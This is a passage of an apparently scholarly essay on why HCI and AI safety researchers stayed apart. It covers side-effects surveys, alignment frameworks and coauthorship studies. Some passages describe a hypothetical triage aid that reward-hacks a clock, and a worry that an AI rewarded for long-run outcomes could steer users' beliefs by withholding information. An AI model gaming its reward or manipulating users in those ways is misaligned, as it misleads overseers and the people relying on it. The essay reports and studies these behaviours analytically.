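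Both diagnoses are correct, but each remedy has a weakness on its own. A reward based on time until treatment still depends on somebody logging when treatment began, and a hurried nurse may log it early. With a better display, nurses still have to reject the same bad suggestions all day, and they will eventually tire of it.

The researchers could do better by using the nurses' rejections to retrain the aid. Suppose it makes 40 harmful suggestions in a shift, and nurses using the original screen reject 10 of them. A reward predictor that treated accepted suggestions as good would count the other 30 as good. If the second clock helps nurses reject 30, the predictor would miscount only 10. Suppose retraining then cuts the harmful suggestions to 12 and nurses still catch three-quarters of them. Three would get through, compared with 30 at the start. To calculate that figure, the team would need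 one researcher to measure the aid's errors and the other to measure how many the nurses catch.

### How "side effects" reached CHI

"Negative side effects" is the clearest example of an alignment term that human-centered AI researchers adopted. Saisubramanian and colleagues took the problem from Amodei and colleagues, among others, and defined such effects as undesired consequences that the agent's model leaves out. In their main example, a robot pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug, because its designers hadn't thought about the rug. One of Saisubramanian's colleagues on this work, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, had also worked on the beer-review study.

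They limited themselves to side effects that are unpleasant but not catastrophic, and put the robot's task first. The user sets a "slack", the amount of performance they will give up to avoid damage. In a talk, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian (2021) gave the example of a task with a value of 10 and a slack of 5, so any value from 10 to 15 was acceptable. If those were minutes, the robot could take up to five extra minutes to go round the rug. The penalty for dirtying the rug also depends on how much the particular user minds. Engineers can't work that out from the robot's design, so the theory gave the researchers a reason to ask people.

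Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Roberts surveyed people about the side effects of autonomous systems in a study for CHI 2021. They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a preliminary questionnaire, invited 300 of them to take two surveys, and obtained 183 valid responses to each. One survey described a floor-cleaning robot that sprays water on the wall. The other described a self-driving car that speeds over potholes or brakes hard at stop signs. The researchers asked whether people would tolerate the side effects, trust the system less, help to reduce the problem, and accept slower performance, such as a longer route.

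People's tolerance depended on how severe the effect was, and even those who would tolerate it wanted less of it. They were generally willing to help and to accept slower service, especially from the car, since human drivers also go out of their way to avoid bumpy roads. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives percentages from what appears to be the same survey, though it reports 180 valid responses for each setting.

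| Response | Cleaning robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% for bumps, 57% for hard braking |
| Trust unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust might suffer if the problem continued | 34% | 43% |
| Would install something to reduce the problem | 74% (a protective sheet) | 92.5% (a pothole sensor) |

Respondents were answering about imagined machines, and they might be less patient with a wet wall in their own kitchen. Of those willing to put up the sheet, 64% would spend $10 on it, which is about 48% of everyone surveyed. The researchers invited only people over 30, whom they thought less likely to game the survey.

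Saisubramanian and Zilberstein used the survey to test whether people care about minor side effects and will change their surroundings to prevent them, as their algorithm assumes. The robot shows a few sample routes, and a "designer", typically the user, moves the rug or covers it. In the box-pushing simulation, the designer needed at most five sample routes to find a change that prevented the damage. Simple approval and disapproval worked badly by comparison, because unless the robot generalised from people's reactions, it replaced each forbidden action with another that could be just as harmful. But a program chose the changes in these simulations, and the researchers left it to future work to check whether people would think those changes were the best ones.

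The 2022 paper cites the CHI study as evidence that users are willing to make such changes. This counts as use because evidence about people's attitudes supported the design of an alignment method. But the same researchers worked on both papers, so the citation doesn't show that HCI researchers in general had adopted the idea.

HCI researchers probably took up the alignment meaning of "side effects" because it describes something users can see. A person can notice a wet wall or a sudden jolt without knowing about a reward function, whereas the nurse in the triage case can't recognise reward hacking until she learns what the aid was trained to do. The phrase was also familiar in HCI before 2016. *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing* (Jameson, 2009) analysed nine classes of side effect that AI can have on the usability of an interactive system. Jameson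 was concerned with the user's experience of the system, while Amodei and colleagues were concerned with damage to its surroundings.

The term "side effects" is also of limited use in HCI because Saisubramanian's classification includes effects that nobody observes, and a survey of attitudes can't reveal much about those. Most of the research stayed technical as well. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* notes that, with few exceptions, researchers had studied side effects in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent choosing actions step by step, or in similar models. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a public collection of real incidents, with the setting, place and date of each, meant to help researchers move beyond simple gridworlds.

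### Three kinds of alignment

Terry and colleagues attempted a fuller translation in a paper first posted in November 2023. In a later revision, they borrowed the idea of "bidirectional alignment" from Shen and colleagues' 2024 review. They started with Norman's description of using a computer, in which a person has to work out how to tell the machine what to do and then understand what it has done. With generative AI, the user describes a result and the system chooses the steps. Terry and colleagues divided alignment according to the stages of this interaction, with the example of a user telling a coding assistant, "Write a TODO app."

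**Specification alignment** means agreeing on what the AI should do. Suppose a user asks for a program without mentioning a programming language or any features. The assistant might reply that it will use JavaScript and HTML and let people add and delete items, so the user can correct it before it starts. The assistant should also make clear what it can't do, for example if the user wants a language it has never learned.

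**Process alignment** means agreeing on how the AI should do a task. For example, a coding assistant might list the software libraries it plans to use. If the real process is too hard to control, designers can offer a simpler stand-in, which Terry and colleagues called a "surrogate process". In one spreadsheet system, the AI writes code and translates it into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the system writes new code from them. People who tried it found the steps useful for understanding the code and fixing errors.

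**Evaluation alignment** means helping the user check and understand the result. The assistant could run the app in an isolated test environment, or add comments to the code. Some results are much harder to check. Terry and colleagues mentioned the machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which twelve referees could not certify after four years. They also warned that people may be unable, even in theory, to fully verify what very advanced systems produce. The same difficulty led alignment researchers to work on scalable oversight.

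They suggested offering methods from alignment training directly to users. If debate helps a rater judge an answer during training, it might also help someone using the finished product. The suggestion is sensible, but it needed testing with users. They thanked Geoffrey Irving, who had helped develop debate, among others.

The translation also left out much of what worried alignment researchers. Terry and colleagues considered only an end user with a specific goal, and limited their coverage of AI safety, deceptive AI and "specification gaming" (another name for reward hacking). In the triage case, the aid could recommend the same patient the nurse would choose, and she still wouldn't know that the developers had rewarded the aid for stopping a clock. Better support for evaluation might help her notice, but she would need the developers to change the reward.

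A later paper, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), uses the three-part division to argue that tests of a model's answers miss failures that appear when people use the model. Under this division, a model that gives correct answers still fails at evaluation alignment if its users can't verify them.

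## Why contact did not lead to a joint research agenda

Terry and colleagues restated alignment in terms of interface design, so researchers could overcome the difference in vocabulary. But their paper appeared in November 2023, fourteen years after the AAAI panel met. Nobody seems to have measured how far apart HCI and AI safety researchers were in the years between. The closest substitutes are a study of coauthorship in AI safety and AI ethics and a review of how different fields collect human feedback.

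### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at the twelve conferences they studied. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper then got a score equal to the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Authors got scores in the same way, based on all their papers combined. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed.

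Most co-author links (83.1%) stayed within one camp. If researchers from two camps of equal size had paired up at random, about half of the links would have. This suggests a real separation between the camps, but its extent is hard to judge.

By these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the paper would need scores of 1 and 0 at once. Links between the camps can therefore exist only if Roytburg and Miller assigned mixed authors, who are just over half of the total, to one camp or the other, and they don't explain how they did this. Writing a safety paper together also moves both co-authors' scores towards safety, so the method itself produces some agreement between co-authors. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against chance by shuffling the labels among the authors, but this doesn't correct for the effect.

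They also concluded that the connection between the two fields is fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected people. The top 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the chains. (The abstract attributes a figure of more than 85% to 5% of papers, but the results rank authors.) But with the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and little of it is specific to safety and ethics.

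Their figures for how many pairs of authors a short chain can join suggest a more modest gap.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each camp, below the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller expected by chance. But they connected an even smaller share of the pairs in which both authors were from ethics.

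The study includes no HCI conferences, and its keyword lists show how hard HCI papers would be to classify. "Human feedback" and "scalable oversight" are safety keywords, while "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" are ethics keywords. Two teams could run almost the same experiment on people correcting a machine and be put in different groups because their abstracts used different phrases, so the 83.1% figure partly reflects vocabulary.

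### Feedback that each field leaves unused

The review by Shen and colleagues does include HCI. They collected 34,213 publications, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024, from conferences including CHI, NeurIPS and the main language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,136, and written criteria reduced them to 411. Two people coded each paper and agreed 78% of the time.

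Shen and colleagues found that the fields asked people for different kinds of feedback. Researchers in machine learning and language processing mostly asked people to rate or rank a system's outputs, and used the answers as training data. HCI researchers seldom studied ratings and rankings. They let people respond in more varied ways, such as with sketches or information about their location, and analysed the responses to understand the people who gave them. Shen and colleagues concluded that AI developers were not making full use of these richer kinds of feedback. They also found far more work on automatic evaluation of AI systems than on evaluation with people involved.

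Useful feedback can get lost between the two fields, as the invented triage aid illustrates. A nurse who crosses out the aid's suggestion on a plan of the ward and draws an arrow to another bed rejects the suggestion and also shows the developers why, because the arrow points to the patient who needed her more. Somebody would have to translate the arrow before a reward predictor built to learn from pairwise comparisons could use it. An HCI researcher would know how to design the drawing tool, but might never ask what a training algorithm could do with the drawings.

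The review by Shen and colleagues probably overstates the gap somewhat, because it concentrated on language models and left out games, physical robots, self-driving cars, and reinforcement learning without human interaction. Those criteria would exclude some of the closest contact of the period, including Berkeley's cooking game and the CHI survey about cleaning robots and cars.

### Topics divided before anyone met

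Human-centered AI and AI safety researchers had met for years without agreeing on common methods. Five explanations are plausible, and each has at least one case against it.

Organisers often separated the subjects in advance. The AAAI panel had one subgroup for collaboration and another for loss of control, and the Partnership on AI later had a pillar for each. A group with its own topic can finish its work without consulting anyone else, so a shared problem, such as a tired supervisor's attention, can easily be overlooked by both groups. Roytburg and Miller complain that calls for papers also still tend to put safety and ethics in different tracks, even at a conference founded to combine them. The claim that this practice also kept safety apart from HCI is an inference from the forums' programmes and publications.

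In their agenda for cooperative AI, Dafoe and colleagues put human-machine interaction and alignment under one heading but then set both aside. The shared heading gave nobody a reason to work on the two together.

The division may have been as much an effect of the gap as a cause of it. The title of a 2009 article by Jonathan Grudin, which Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) cite in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, already called AI and HCI "two fields divided by a common focus". Organisers who wanted well-informed discussions had good reason to group people who knew the same literature.

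### Principles and questions instead of experiments

Many of the forums produced documents that people could write without doing research together. The Asilomar conference of 2017 produced 23 principles, and the Partnership on AI's collaboration group produced 36 questions. Two researchers can sign the same principle without changing their methods. Planning an experiment together would quickly show them where they differ, because they would have to agree on who takes part, what to measure and which result would prove them wrong.

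This explanation is also an inference, but the later use of the two kinds of product supports it. It is hard to find anyone who used the 36 questions, whereas researchers at several institutions used the cooking game for years. DeepMind's team could challenge Berkeley's conclusion about human data because both teams had run the same task.

But HCI researchers had a chance to join safety experiments at least once, and they did not visibly take it. In 2019 Irving and Askell called for studies of human judges and OpenAI offered jobs, though the call was addressed to social scientists and did not name HCI. SafeLife is another difficult case, because it was an experimental benchmark that its designers could build and test without studying users. A shared experiment seems to help only if it needs skills from both communities and its planners realise this.

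### Expectations, careers and money

Researchers also had different expectations of future AI. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that someone who expects fast or sudden progress has more reason to prepare for advanced systems now than someone who expects time to solve today's problems first. Shen and colleagues found that most studies of human-AI collaboration assumed the AI was less capable than the person it assisted, whereas research on scalable oversight assumes the AI may be more capable. The Pittsburgh workshop fits this explanation well, because parts of the audience were amused when Horvitz raised superintelligence. The work of Saisubramanian and colleagues does not fit it, because they could study side effects with users without a view on superintelligence.

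Careers and funding may also have kept people in their own fields. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, noted that AI researchers avoided advanced AI partly because they feared for their respectability. He added that the National Science Foundation, a major American funder, judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, and that scientists often take the impacts less seriously. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funding streams and departments for the divide between safety and ethics. Neither source examined HCI careers, so applying their points to HCI is an inference. The safety workshop of December 2022 fits this explanation, since its organisers tied half the prize money to existential risk. But the Future of Life Institute's grants paid Manuela Veloso and Brian Ziebart, who both worked on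 robots around people, to do research on AI safety.

### Too few systems that interested both

For most of the period, the two communities studied different kinds of AI systems. In HCI, a typical system gave a person advice about a review or a patient. In alignment research, it was often an agent that moved around a grid and had no user. Neither HCI's better explanations of advice nor alignment research's penalties that stopped an agent from breaking things helped with the other community's systems.

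Conversational language models are relevant to both fields. People use them directly, so HCI researchers can study how users check their answers. Developers also train them on human judgements, so alignment researchers want to know how good those judgements are. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment addressed both questions. The earlier lack of a shared system to study may explain why contact did not lead to a joint agenda, though this is an inference from timing, since the clearest joint work comes at the end of the period.

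Researchers from either community could have used earlier systems, such as Knox and Stone's 2009 set-up or Berkeley's cooking game, to study how people teach or supervise a machine, and a few did.

The arrival of language models did not close the gap between the fields. The papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed were largely about language models, yet the fields still collected different feedback from the people who used the models. Studying a common system makes joint work easier to start, since neither side has to build a new test for the other, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will start.

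### The case that the exchange was real

All five explanations assume that something failed. A defender of these contacts could reply that many ideas passed between the two fields, and that the main things missing were credit for those ideas and a common vocabulary.

Human-centered AI and AI safety do seem to have connected, and learning from human feedback is the best evidence. Christiano and colleagues drew on earlier work by Knox and Stone on how people teach machines. Chen and colleagues describe learning from human preferences as the dominant approach behind many alignment methods in 2026.

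Several people connected the two fields, including Anca Dragan at Berkeley and Ece Kamar, who worked on both the beer-review experiment and research on the side effects of AI systems. Eric Horvitz presented principles for interfaces that share initiative with their users at CHI in 1999, and in 2021 he co-wrote an article on cooperative AI in *Nature* with Allan Dafoe and others.

The defender could also point to work that is HCI but isn't labeled as such, such as the rating task for Sparrow and the debate experiments with human players. A search for the label would miss both. Even Roytburg and Miller warn that they measured social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of shared ideas. In their data, 71.2% of the links between papers stayed within one camp, compared with 83.1% of the links between authors. They take this as a sign that the literature is better integrated than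 its authors.

On this view, a joint agenda was also the wrong thing to hope for. Fields can borrow from each other for decades without merging, and researchers can take a method from a paper without attending a workshop. The forums' organisers mostly promised discussion, which did take place.

The argument that the two fields exchanged ideas and only the credit was missing is good for algorithms but much weaker for what HCI knows about people. If alignment researchers had used HCI findings without credit, those findings should appear in alignment papers under other names, and mostly they don't. Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of human error and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left theirs open, when HCI researchers could have helped to measure both. The fields' different vocabularies may help explain why nobody did, but better credit would not have supplied the missing measurements.

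The people who connected the fields also had less effect on their colleagues than their careers suggest. Someone who knows both literatures can put the right ideas into a paper even if her co-authors never learn the other field. Kamar's papers are valuable for that reason, but they don't show that other side-effects researchers began to run surveys. Roytburg and Miller found that the share of links within one camp rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, so such people also matter to the connection between safety and ethics.

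Horvitz is the strongest evidence that well-placed people were not enough to produce a joint agenda. He knew both HCI and AI, and took the long-term questions seriously enough to commission a study of them. Yet the research agendas he helped set still listed collaboration with machines and loss of control as separate topics.

### Proposals to bridge the near and the long term

Other people had noticed that researchers on AI's effects were splitting into camps, and from 2018 they published proposals for bringing the camps together. The proposals were about researchers with near-term concerns, usually privacy, bias or accidents with self-driving cars, and those with long-term concerns, usually the risks of much more capable AI.

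Baum called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and tried to give each a fair account of the other. He wrote that many futurists start from the principle that all lives, including future ones, count equally, and then look for whatever could affect the most lives. He found it ironic that the same principle leads others to put racial bias in today's systems first. He wanted the camps to stop arguing about which effects matter most and to unite as "societalists", who think AI should benefit society, against "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake.

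Baum proposed three kinds of joint work for the near-term and long-term camps. They could encourage AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, preferably starting with near-term issues because those are easier to promote. They could support policies that build expertise in government. They could also do technical research that is useful in both the near and long term, such as Amodei and colleagues' list of safety problems. Amodei had said in an interview that people from both camps praised the list. It is a fair example of research that serves both near-term and long-term safety, but this praise did not give HCI a place in the work.

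*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that each camp had practical reasons to read the other's work. Those with long-term concerns should take an interest in today's research directions, policies and collaborations, because these could affect how things turn out much later. Those with immediate concerns could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

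At the AIES conference in February 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels themselves. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate choices:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study effects on society now or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether to stay with well-understood problems or take on speculative ones.
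- Extremity: whether to consider harm of any size or give priority to the largest.

Each question is a matter of degree, and the answers can differ for the same problem. For example, an unfair algorithm already in use is a problem of current capabilities, but it might have long-term impacts by entrenching inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected problems like this because they fit neither label.

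Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels led people to argue past each other. Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, had argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk today. They recommended that researchers say exactly what they mean by the two labels, state the beliefs behind their priorities, and try to understand other people's. Conferences, workshops and journals could help by making room for debate about these basic disagreements.

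This advice is sensible, and it would have helped in Pittsburgh, where nobody asked Richard Mallah a question after his talk. It would have done less to bring HCI and safety researchers together, because none of the four choices is about method. The two researchers in the triage example could agree on all four, since both study a current system whose harm is immediate, well understood and fairly limited. They would still use different methods, with one plotting the reward against the time until treatment and the other watching the nurses.

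*Bridging the gap* borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from law for use in AI policy. In such an agreement, people settle on a course of action without agreeing on the reasons for it. That may suit policy, where the goal is to agree on action. In research, it has the same drawback as the Asilomar principles, because people can accept it without changing their work.

### Barriers that participants still name

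In September 2025, Chen and colleagues held a workshop on how to build teams of people and AI that do better than either alone. It followed much of this advice. They chose 70 participants from 43 institutions in eight countries, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. Two experts with different backgrounds led each topic, and participants moved between topics in six mixed groups.

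The resulting paper puts that HCI question into the notation of alignment research. Let r be the reward for an outcome. A person and an AI complement each other if

r(person and AI) > max[r(person alone), r(AI alone)].

The beer-review experiment meets this condition, but the earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews does not, because the AI did better alone than with a person.

Chen and colleagues then let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far between the person and the AI. In an invented example, a coding assistant scores 5 points today for a confident answer, but the developer then stops checking its work and a bug takes away 4 points tomorrow. If the assistant instead admits that it is unsure, it scores 3 points today and another 3 tomorrow, because she keeps checking. Admitting uncertainty therefore scores 6 points over the two days and the confident answer only 1,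 but a system that learns from people's ratings of single answers would learn to give the confident answer.

When asked what was holding such work back, participants most often said that there was too little theory of human-AI interaction. The existing theory is scattered across HCI, cognitive science and organisational psychology, and AI systems change quickly. Participants found it hard to study real use because companies own many of the deployed systems and don't share the data. They also lacked common measures, good datasets, interactive test environments and studies that follow people over time.

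The last complaint supports the explanation about experiments, because six years after Berkeley released its cooking game, participants still wanted places where both kinds of researcher could test their ideas on the same task. The complaint about company data adds to the explanation about careers and money. A university researcher may now be willing to move between fields but still be unable to see how people use the most important systems.

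The division of topics has also survived. One objection that Chen and colleagues answer is that complementarity is a matter of workflow design, and so belongs to HCI, human factors or organisational design rather than alignment. They reply that a model's behaviour affects what people pay attention to, when they check its work and how much they delegate, so changing the workflow may not be enough and developers may also have to train the model differently. They also discuss a worry that alignment researchers would recognise, that an AI rewarded for long-run results might learn to steer its user's beliefs, for example by withholding information, and justify this by the better outcome.

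The paper does not list disagreement about how capable AI will become as a barrier, but that disagreement may persist. The participants had all applied to attend a workshop on human-AI teams, and researchers who think future systems will leave people with little to contribute would have had less reason to apply.
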